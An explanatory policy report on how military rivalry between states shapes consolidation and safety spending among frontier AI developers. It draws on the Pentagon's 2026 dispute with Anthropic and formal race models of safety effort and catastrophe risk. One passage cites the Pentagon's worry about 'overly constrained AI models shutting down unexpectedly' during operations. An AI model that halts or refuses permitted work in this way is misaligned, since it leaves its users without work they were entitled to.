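# How Military Competition Between States Affects Consolidation and Safety Investment Among AI Developers

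## Background: military rivalry, market structure and safety investment

Military rivalry is competition between states for military advantage, in peace or war, and includes the fear of falling behind. Governments increasingly see artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of that advantage, but private companies build most of the leading systems. Military rivalry can therefore affect how many companies develop advanced AI, which of them governments favour, and how much those companies spend on making their systems safe. The companies at issue are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable current AI models.

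In January 2026, the US defence ministry, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adopted a strategy that treats military AI as a race against adversaries. The Department of War (2026) told its commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its designers and users intend. The department also made it a primary purchasing criterion that the newest models reach military users within 30 days of public release, and required contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use".

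Mint's *Pentagon taps Boeing, Lockheed Martin in first step to blacklist Anthropic* cited a report that Anthropic's Claude was then the only AI model operating inside the military's classified systems. But the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and in March the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). By then eight other companies had agreements to supply AI for classified networks. A government worried about foreign rivals had taken business from one developer, offered it to others, and penalised a safety restriction. It is much harder to find out whether any of these companies now spends more or less on safety.

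### Measuring consolidation

Consolidation is a fall in the number of independent developers, or a rise in the market share held by the largest. Mergers, exits and unequal state support can cause it. Counting developers misses cases where every firm survives but one gains a much larger share, so economists and competition authorities generally use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* defines it as the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. The index approaches zero in a market of many small firms and reaches 10,000 under a monopoly. US authorities consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

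If four firms each have a quarter of the market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 4 × 25², or 2,500. If one closes and the other three split its share equally, the index rises to about 3,333. If a single favoured firm takes the whole share instead, the market divides 50, 25 and 25 and the index reaches 3,750. State support can also raise the index without any firm closing. For example, if the favoured firm grows to 40 percent and the other three shrink to 20 percent each, the index is 2,800.

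Whether concentration rises or falls depends on how the market is defined. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of its rules for judging mergers, officials calculate shares within a "relevant market". For AI, that market could be defined in several ways, including by total revenue, computing power or military contracts. In the narrow market for AI on classified networks, the Pentagon's agreements replaced a dominant supplier with several and so probably lowered concentration. The ban on Anthropic could still raise concentration in the wider market if it weakened Anthropic, which competes with larger companies.

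Concentration also depends on whether it is measured within countries or across them. Four firms of equal size have a combined index of 2,500 wherever they are based, but each national index is 5,000 if two countries have two firms each and 10,000 if four countries have one each. A country can thus consolidate completely while the number of rivals in the world stays the same. This would happen if each state backed a national champion (a firm the state supports with money, contracts or protection so that it can compete with foreign rivals) and the champion displaced all domestic competitors. A single national project would go further and merge a country's frontier development into one state-led or state-supervised organisation.

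### Measuring safety investment

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power or time that a developer devotes to preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control. Researchers might measure it by the number of people in safety teams, the share of computing power used for safety experiments, or the weeks of testing between the end of training and release. The choice of measure can change the result, since a developer that doubles its safety staff while tripling its total staff has raised its safety investment in absolute terms but cut it as a share of the total. Some work is also hard to classify, because making a model follow instructions more reliably helps both safety and sales.

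Spending more on safety does not necessarily reduce danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence on whether these work over the long term.

A developer's safety investment can go toward product safety, security or reliability. Product safety concerns harm from the system itself, through accidents, misuse or loss of control. Security concerns theft, above all theft of the model by a rival state. Reliability for the military user means the system works when a commander needs it. Military rivalry gives governments an obvious reason to care about security and reliability, but its effect on product safety is less obvious. These aims can conflict, as they did in the Anthropic dispute. The company regarded its limits on weapons and surveillance as safeguards, while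 the Pentagon saw them as a threat to reliability. The appeals court's majority accepted the Pentagon's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

A restriction of this kind would not appear in a safety budget, because it reduces a developer's sales rather than using staff or computing power. The dispute also does not prove that the Pentagon rejects every such limit. Broadband Breakfast, in *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), quotes OpenAI as saying that its own Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. Part of the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic was about procedure. Mint reported that officials thought it impractical to seek approval for individual uses.

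Even reliability does not automatically improve under rivalry. The January strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that slow new systems, and it sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

### How rivalry reaches the firms

The most direct channel is procurement, meaning government purchasing and its conditions. Large orders favour the firms that win them, and clearance for secret work can keep newcomers out. Newer companies told Reuters that clearance took less than three months after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, down from 18 months or longer (Republic World, *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*). Procurement can therefore also spread business among more firms. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) names Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as the Pentagon's partners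 in July 2025. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies, including cloud and chip companies, and the department says it aims to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. One of the eight, Reflection AI, had not yet released a model, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

The conditions a military attaches to its purchases affect safety more than the amount it spends. The 30-day rule starts at public release, so it puts more time pressure on the military's own checks than on the developer's testing before release, although it rewards companies that update often. A ministry could equally require evidence of testing as a condition of sale.

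Subsidy works more slowly. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a Chatham House paper, Bego (2026) describes defence spending as a form of industrial policy that helps domestic firms grow. This can entrench a national champion, particularly if the government feels obliged to rescue a company it considers vital to national security. But Bego argues that the global market could become less concentrated, because fear of dependence on American and Chinese suppliers is leading more states to build up their own AI industries. She calls her scenarios speculative, and much of her evidence concerns drones and other military applications, which cost far less to develop than a frontier model. Subsidy could pay for safety work that a firm under commercial pressure would skip. But a company that expects a rescue has less to fear from its own mistakes, and Bego warns that governments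 and companies that depend on each other may feel pressure to remove safeguards.

Governments can also protect firms from foreign buyers and from competition law. A ban on foreign takeovers keeps a developer under domestic ownership, though a struggling firm that cannot sell to a foreign buyer may close or be bought by a domestic competitor. Leniency towards domestic mergers leads more directly to consolidation. US authorities presume that a merger is likely to enhance market power if it adds more than 100 points to the index in a highly concentrated market. A merger between two of the four equal firms described above would add 1,250, but a government might still approve it to create a stronger national competitor. Protection could improve or worsen safety, because a protected firm has less reason to hurry but also fewer competitors whose standards might embarrass it into improving its own.

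However, more rivalry does not always mean fewer firms, and consolidation can also follow a decline in rivalry. When the Cold War ended, Western defence spending fell steeply and the defence industry rapidly consolidated into a few large companies, as Bego recalls.

Secrecy favours consolidation because it adds fixed costs, such as secure buildings and vetted staff, that large companies can afford more easily, and because it stops methods from spreading to developers that are behind. It improves security against theft, but it can harm product safety by keeping outside researchers away and preventing developers from learning from each other's accidents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a proposal for governments to help competing developers report incidents and share information, which is difficult if the incidents are classified.

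Military rivalry can loosen or tighten regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how American policymakers invoke a race with China to argue for light rules at home. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, contrasted outracing China with European-style regulation. Lighter rules reduce legally required safety work, but they may also help small firms, for which compliance is a heavier burden. Fear of a rival can also lead to new controls. An American executive order of June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity provides for voluntary model testing by the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. These tests are most likely to cover dangers that worry a security agency, such as cyberattacks, and may omit other harms.

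The last channel is the perceived prize. A race is a contest in which arriving first, or being ahead, brings a reward that later arrivals do not get, and whether states are in such a race over AI is itself disputed. Where governments and investors believe that they are, a larger prize can attract new developers, or persuade a government to pool talent and computing power in one place. Its effect on safety is the subject of a short model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), AGI being artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The model defines a state's security as

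U = m(own) − ψ × m(rival)

Here m is AI capability and ψ is a positive number measuring the strength of the rivalry. If one state pauses for alignment work while the other carries on, its relative position worsens. When alignment work slows capability growth, each state does the minimum, which is less than would be best for them jointly.

This result depends on the safety-performance trade-off, the assumption that resources spent on safety are lost to capability or speed. A military that cannot use an unreliable system has some reason to doubt this assumption. The formula also has no term for the damage from an accident, so a state would cut alignment work even if ψ were zero. To isolate the effect of rivalry, a model has to include that damage and specify who bears it. Part of it is a hazard externality, the share of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others and that the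 developer therefore ignores.

### Separating military from commercial causes

The hazard externality exists even without military rivalry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as an ordinary market failure, since companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Commercial competition worsens it, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Training costs have also risen, which limits the number of firms that can stay at the frontier whatever governments do. Military rivalry intensified over the same years, and Bego puts defence spending at a level not seen since the early Cold War. If the number of developers falls or safety work shrinks, any of these factors could be the cause.

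There is also no comparison group of similar frontier developers in states outside the rivalry, because most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, the two main rivals. Causation may also run from commercial progress to military rivalry, because rapid progress gives defence ministries more to fear. The definition of "competitive dynamics" in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers both companies and "state-like actors", and both strategic and economic advantage, so an expert's rating of that risk can't be used to separate rivalry between states from competition between companies.

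The ban on Anthropic may not solve the problem, even though it hit one developer at a known date. The Pentagon chose Anthropic because of its safety restrictions, so any later difference between its safety work and that of its competitors may have existed before the ban. The ban's effect is also hard to separate from very large commercial forces. Anthropic claims that the ban cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Nobody can observe what it would have raised without the ban.

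Official documents help establish motives. The January strategy names adversaries as the reason for speed, which links the 30-day rule to military rivalry more firmly than any correlation could. Still, politicians and executives may cite a foreign rival to support a policy they want for commercial reasons.

Other kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. With formal models, researchers can vary rivalry while holding everything else fixed and see which assumptions drive a result, but they cannot test whether those assumptions hold for real developers. Arguments for and against national projects identify mechanisms and incentives, often without showing how strong they are. Experiments can assign competitive pressure at random, which provides the missing comparison group, but the players risk only a small payment or nothing. Expert surveys record only beliefs. Past wars and arms races involved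 real danger and money, but there are few of them, and in many the state directed the work much more closely than it directs AI companies today. The record of AI developers since 2025 covers the relevant firms and technology, but it is short, and for safety spending it depends heavily on what the companies choose to disclose.

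## Formal models of how rivalry changes safety effort

In most formal models of an AI race, a competitor that puts more effort into safety becomes less likely to win. The models show how much safety each competitor chooses when it expects the others to act in their own interest. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple version that many later researchers have extended. The models below hold the number of competitors fixed, so any change in safety comes from how fiercely they compete, what they know, or how the technology works.

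### The basic race model

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. At 0.4, as Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a team considers a rival's success 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

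Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The second team therefore overtakes if

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s

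which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader cannot go above this level without losing. It has no reason to go below it either, since it would win anyway and would only make a disaster more likely. So the result is

leader's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5. The second team's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it overtakes (0.5 − 0.2) or concedes (0.6 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by cutting safety to overtake.

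Information makes this race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that fall at random between 0 and 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a probability of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own; 33 percent if each knows only its own; and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if its rival is weak too. When both teams know both capabilities, even a strong leader cuts safety if its rival is close behind. Knowing both capabilities can still be safer than knowing only one's own if enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking.

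### Enmity as a measure of military rivalry

Military rivalry looks like a case of high enmity. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply the model to states competing for a dangerous military technology. They presume the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Nazi Germany. In their model, higher enmity either lowers safety or leaves it unchanged.

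Enmity also depends on the size of the prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that even bitter rivals have little reason to cut corners to build a slightly better fighter jet first, because losing that race would do them little harm. Companies with no military connections can also have high enmity if the winner takes the whole market.

Bova and colleagues use the model to study companies that promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose each company would donate half of its prize to causes, and values a dollar donated to them at 60 percent of a dollar of its own profit. These pledges lower an enmity of 1 to an effective 0.625 and, with a lead of 0.2, raise the safety level from 0.2 to 0.32. Enmity falls because each company has less to lose if a rival wins, even though the companies' attitudes toward each other have not changed. High enmity therefore does not show whether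 the pressure on safety is military or commercial.

The formula also implies that military rivalry has little further effect on safety where commercial competition is already intense. With a lead of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts safety from 0.5 to 0.4, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 cuts safety only from 0.22 to 0.20. If the lead is 1 or more, the leader can maintain full safety at any enmity up to 1. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

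Military rivalry can also change other parts of the model. A state that heavily funds its leading developer may widen that developer's lead, and a wider lead raises safety in the formula. Official secrecy changes what competitors know about each other. The international models treat each state as a single player that chooses its level of safety. In practice, companies make many of those choices, so hostility between governments affects safety only indirectly in those cases.

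*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to separating the two kinds of competition, because its model gives developers small earnings in each round and a separate, large prize for finishing first. Unsafe developers work faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers copy whichever behaviour earns the most.

In a short race, developers' payoffs depend mostly on the final prize. If unsafe developers are s times as fast as safe ones, safe behaviour spreads only when the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If they are 1.5 times as fast, this threshold is 78 percent. When the probability is between 33 and 78 percent, developers would be better off if they all worked safely, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. Ordinary earnings matter more in a long race. In one example with a 60 percent probability of a setback, unsafe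 developers dominate short races and safe developers dominate long ones.

A decisive military advantage resembles the final prize, and sales revenue resembles the earnings in each round. On this reading, military rivalry harms safety if it convinces developers that the race is short and the final prize matters most. But a company that hopes to capture an entire market may think the same way, so the military and commercial cases are not fully separate. Han and colleagues also conclude that below 33 percent everyone gains from unsafe development, but they count only the developers' gains. Including harm to bystanders would narrow that range.

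### Luck, secrecy and mistaken beliefs

In the basic model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If a state's performance is its capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × performance lead))

The number m measures decisiveness, or how reliably better performance leads to victory. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1, and 88 percent when m is 10. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety raises a state's chance of winning only slightly, so states take more care. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect luck to matter a lot early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work. They expect races to become more decisive, and usually more dangerous, as the remaining steps become clearer.

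Luck also changes the effect of secrecy. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer, because weak states can see how far behind they are and have less reason to gamble. The claim that information makes races more dangerous therefore holds only for decisive races.

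A state that overestimates its rival may cut safety unnecessarily. In the basic model, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 should choose a safety level of 0.5. If it wrongly believes its lead is only 0.1, it chooses 0.25.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar mistake in the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, hoping the United States would give way. Although they never proved their claims, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States sped up its own programme. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This case is better evidence about speed than about safety, since the number of missiles is not evidence of whether engineers skipped precautions.

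### When laggards gamble and when they give up

Overestimating a rival can also weaken a race, because a state that believes it is hopelessly behind may stop competing, which removes the pressure on the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why countries such as Argentina and Brazil did not race to build nuclear weapons. But these countries had other reasons to abstain, including access to peaceful nuclear technology and the risk of international retaliation.

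A lagging state is more dangerous when it still has a chance of winning. In a draft of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. The technology is completely safe at the highest level of knowledge, which gives the states a good reason to wait.

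In the model of Stafford and colleagues, the laggard deploys early only if enmity is high and its inferior technology has a reasonable chance of success. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance more safely, so a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, a bigger lead never makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because the leader always wins in that model, so the laggard's recklessness has no direct consequences. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard can win or cause a disaster on its own.

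Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can make a disaster more likely. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful versions of the technology if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Just above 17 percent, the laggard may hold back. Reducing the risk from just above this level to just below it therefore increases the total danger, because the laggard starts to deploy. Further improvements reduce the danger again.

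In Stafford and colleagues' model, technical safety research can lead states to use more dangerous versions of AI, an effect known as risk compensation. This is less likely when enmity is high, because hostile states already use their most dangerous versions. Military rivalry in this model therefore reduces caution but also makes safety research more reliably useful. These estimates are optimistic, because Stafford and colleagues use the safest outcome whenever their model allows several.

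The laggard's mistakes also weaken the leader's incentive to be careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser's safety contributes to the overall risk. When neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, their formula implies that safety is 45 percent lower if both states contribute equally to the risk than if only the winner matters. When enmity is 0.5, safety is 25 percent lower. Both figures assume that states were not already choosing full safety. Safety falls because part of each state's caution now protects a future in which its rival wins. A hostile state places little value on that future, so military rivalry can enlarge the hazard externality.

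Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) describes how a leader may be able to persuade a laggard to give up one kind of technology by sharing other discoveries. Such a pact needs no outside enforcement, but it does not work for every gap between the two. If the gap is too small, the leader may be unwilling to share.

### Cheaper computing power and subsidies

Governments can also change the race by making its inputs cheaper. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The effect of a price change depends on three parameters: α, how responsive safety is to extra computing power; β, how responsive performance is; and θ, how quickly safety becomes harder to achieve as performance improves.

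If the competitors are identical, more expensive computing power increases safety only when

θ > α/β

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1. If θ is 0.5, a developer that doubles its computing power for both purposes improves its odds of avoiding a disaster by 19 percent. If θ is 1.5, its odds fall by 16 percent, because its more capable system is much harder to make safe. Cheaper computing power therefore makes the race safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety improves predictably with computing power, but acknowledge much less research on this than on performance. It is therefore uncertain which case applies to current AI.

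In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its competitors can no longer keep up and it can use its cheap computing power for safety. A small subsidy may do harm, because the competitors remain in the race and the favoured developer increases its performance faster than its safety.

This result requires that nobody matches the subsidy, so it offers only conditional support for national champions. If two rival states subsidize their champions equally, computing power becomes cheaper for both and the effect again depends on θ. Military rivalry makes a matching subsidy more likely.

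Jensen and colleagues find that if a government can afford only a modest subsidy, supporting the more productive developer is often safer than helping its weaker competitor catch up. Supporting a more cautious developer reliably helps only if it is much more cautious than its competitor. If the difference is small, the subsidy may push the competitor to take bigger risks. Jensen's summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests that a conditional subsidy, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit, would probably be much better. The paper did not test this, and an audit would help only if it measured safety well.

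### When safety improves performance

Most of these results depend on the assumption that safety reduces performance. If safety instead added to a team's score in the basic model (c + s rather than c − s), every team would choose full safety at any level of enmity, because extra safety would both help the team win and make a disaster less likely.

Jensen and colleagues examine a less extreme case, in which θ is low or negative (a negative θ means that better performance makes safety easier to achieve). In this case, developers maintain high safety even when evenly matched, and helping the weaker one no longer starts a race to the bottom. Their example is self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless the cars are both capable and safe.

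Military rivalry could likewise increase spending on reliability, but only on the kinds of safety that help a developer win. Anthropic's limits on military use made it harder for the company to win. Research on loss of control could help or hurt a developer's chances, because methods that make a model follow instructions more faithfully are useful to a commander, but months of extra testing delay delivery. Military rivalry might therefore shift effort from one kind of safety to another without changing the total much.

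### When rivals can slow down

In the models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., each side chooses once and cannot respond to the other. Restraint is easier to explain in models where rivals can watch each other and adjust.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether self-interested companies would do this without government intervention. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate g, measured as a fraction of full speed. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

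When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other. At high levels, racing is no longer stable but restraint is. If the rate of disaster is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, two equally capable firms gain more from keeping pace with safety than from racing forever when

λ > (1 − g) × (α − β)

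In this model, α is the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β is the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1 per year, the threshold is a disaster rate of 5 percent per year. Meeting this condition does not guarantee restraint, because a firm may still gain by pulling ahead alone.

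Restraint is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster. It is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, because a firm that can conceal its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to the Precipice* reaches almost the opposite result, that more information makes the race more dangerous. Knowing a rival's position encourages firms to cut corners in a single decisive contest, but in a longer one it also lets them punish each other for speeding up, a protection that military secrecy would partly remove.

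Fudenberg and Koh suggest their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But the players in their model care about profits, while a government may accept lower profits for a military lead. The firms also have no control over how fast safety knowledge advances, so the model explains when rivals slow down but not when they spend more on safety research.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model states directly in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They examine when a state would choose to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance across almost all economically relevant work. In their model, each of two states either pauses or races. A pause removes the risk of catastrophe, while racing carries an assumed risk of 15 percent.

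Roussel and colleagues mainly change the basic model by letting a catastrophe be worse than losing the race. In the basic model, a team with an enmity of 1 considers the two equally bad, so it would rather risk a catastrophe than accept defeat. The new model measures how bad a catastrophe is, C, against a safe victory worth 1. In a simplified case, a state's rival has paused, and the state will certainly win if it races and get nothing if it pauses. Racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, so its expected value is 0.85 − 0.15 × C, and the state races unless a catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of victory, the threshold falls to about 3.7.

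Depending on C and on the gap between the states, the full model has four possible outcomes:

- Both states pause because each fears catastrophe more than defeat.
- Both race because each fears its rival's victory more. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- Both would prefer a joint pause, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.
- The leader pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

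Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, much as luck increases caution in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Roussel and colleagues also describe a model by Abraham and colleagues that covers both the case where each state always prefers to race and the case where only mistrust prevents a joint pause. Abraham and colleagues' model includes the returns that states earn before the race ends and their beliefs about costs and timing.

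The 15 percent figure is a weak point. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which researchers estimated the overall chance of very bad outcomes from AI, not the extra risk created by one state's decision to race. They also assume that a pause is completely safe. If some risk remained during a pause, racing would look less bad by comparison.

A state's choice depends on how bad its leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing, and cite open letters from researchers and opinion polls. Those sources provide little evidence of what defence ministries think. The US Department of War's preference for speed in its January 2026 strategy suggests that this fear is not growing there, though the strategy concerns current military systems rather than superintelligence.

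## Formal models of how the number of developers changes safety effort

A government that fears a foreign rival may merge its developers, favour one of them or pay for new ones. A model can predict how these choices affect safety only if it lets the number of competitors vary. Most economists who have built such models find that more competitors make an AI race more dangerous, but the result depends on where a new competitor's resources come from and whether firms can learn from each other's mistakes.

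### A fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety makes it less likely that AGI ends in catastrophe but slows the firm down. The industry's total resources are fixed in the model, so a merger only combines what the firms already have.

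As the number of firms grows, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The same total resources then produce AGI sooner, and a catastrophe becomes more likely once AGI exists. Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explains in a 2026 UChicago Harris article that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

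Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a safe victory is worth 10 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −10 to it no matter who causes it, and the risk of catastrophe is 60 percent. Winning is then worth −2 on average (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10). If a rival wins, the firm gets −6 on average, because it bears the same risk with no chance of a safe victory of its own. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but dropping out would not stop a rival from building it.

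*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for the timing of deployment. If a catastrophe would harm every competitor equally whoever triggers it, that harm cancels out when a competitor compares deploying first with letting a rival deploy first. A worse catastrophe therefore does not deter anyone from deploying first. It does in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a joint pause removes the risk instead of only changing who causes the catastrophe.

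More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the critical number. With fewer firms than that, extra resources make AGI safer because firms spend part of them on safety, whereas with more firms they make it more dangerous. Limits on computing power can therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests that a government first limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

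That resembles backing national champions, but a government can merge only its own firms. If foreign competitors keep the total above the critical number, funding the merged firm could increase the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms rather than states, so this extension assumes that foreign firms behave like domestic ones.

They also find that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to move slowly, because its competitors slow down in response. This may explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions of dollars in development, since a rule that binds every firm removes some of the pressure to cut corners. A cautious public developer could have a similar effect on private firms, but only if it values safety above speed. A government that entered the market to beat a foreign rival would add another competitor to the race.

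### What a month of delay costs a developer

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of adding developers. Each developer in the model has its own computing power, and a new developer doesn't reduce what the others have. Every developer spends a fixed 5 percent on safety research and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. Developers choose only their speed, whereas competitors in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety directly. Going slower helps because safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new level of capability.

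The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes several inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, three developers at full speed finish the race in 18 months, with an assumed 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys what all of them have at stake. If no catastrophe occurs, one developer wins a commercial prize, and all of them keep their "enterprise value".

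Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 12 percent, which corresponds to about an 11 percent probability of catastrophe. The benefit of a month's delay is the cumulative hazard it would remove if every developer delayed. A racing developer accepts the delay only if this benefit is at least

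Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The symbols have the following meanings:

- N is the number of developers.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much value a developer loses by receiving its payoff a month later. Gan assumes 0.25 percent.
- κ is the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan uses 7.5 percent a month, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.
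- π is the prize as a share of everything at stake, or prize ÷ (prize + N × enterprise value). With three developers and a prize three times enterprise value, it is 3 ÷ (3 + 3), or 0.5.

Three equal developers each have a one-in-three chance of winning. If one of them delays by a month, its chance falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which lowers its expected payoff by 2.5 percent. Receiving the payoff later lowers it by another 0.25 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent.

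The developer's own systems create only a third of the industry's hazard, so delaying alone removes only a third as much hazard as a joint delay would. A developer will therefore delay alone only if the benefit of a joint delay is at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. If a rule made all three delay together, none would lose ground to the others, and a benefit of 0.25 percent would be enough.

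Gan's results for different numbers of developers, with the prize at three times enterprise value, are:

| Developers | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

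An extra developer weakens, in two ways, each developer's incentive to slow down. Each developer now accounts for a smaller part of the total hazard, so it ignores more of the benefit of slowing down. It also has one more rival from which it can take the prize.

### How much the result depends on its inputs

Nobody has measured κ for the AI industry. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then chose the value of κ that produces this result in the model. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be to produce an assumed speed, but it can't be used to estimate how fast real developers race.

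It is also hard to say how much of the danger comes from the contest, because the answer depends on which problem is fixed first. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement from a common rule. If developers first had to bear the full cost of the hazard they create, the probability would fall to 33 percent, and ending the contest afterwards would account for only 39 percent of the total improvement. The average of the two estimates is 65 percent. Military rivalry could make the contest fiercer, so the contest's share limits how much of the danger rivalry could explain.

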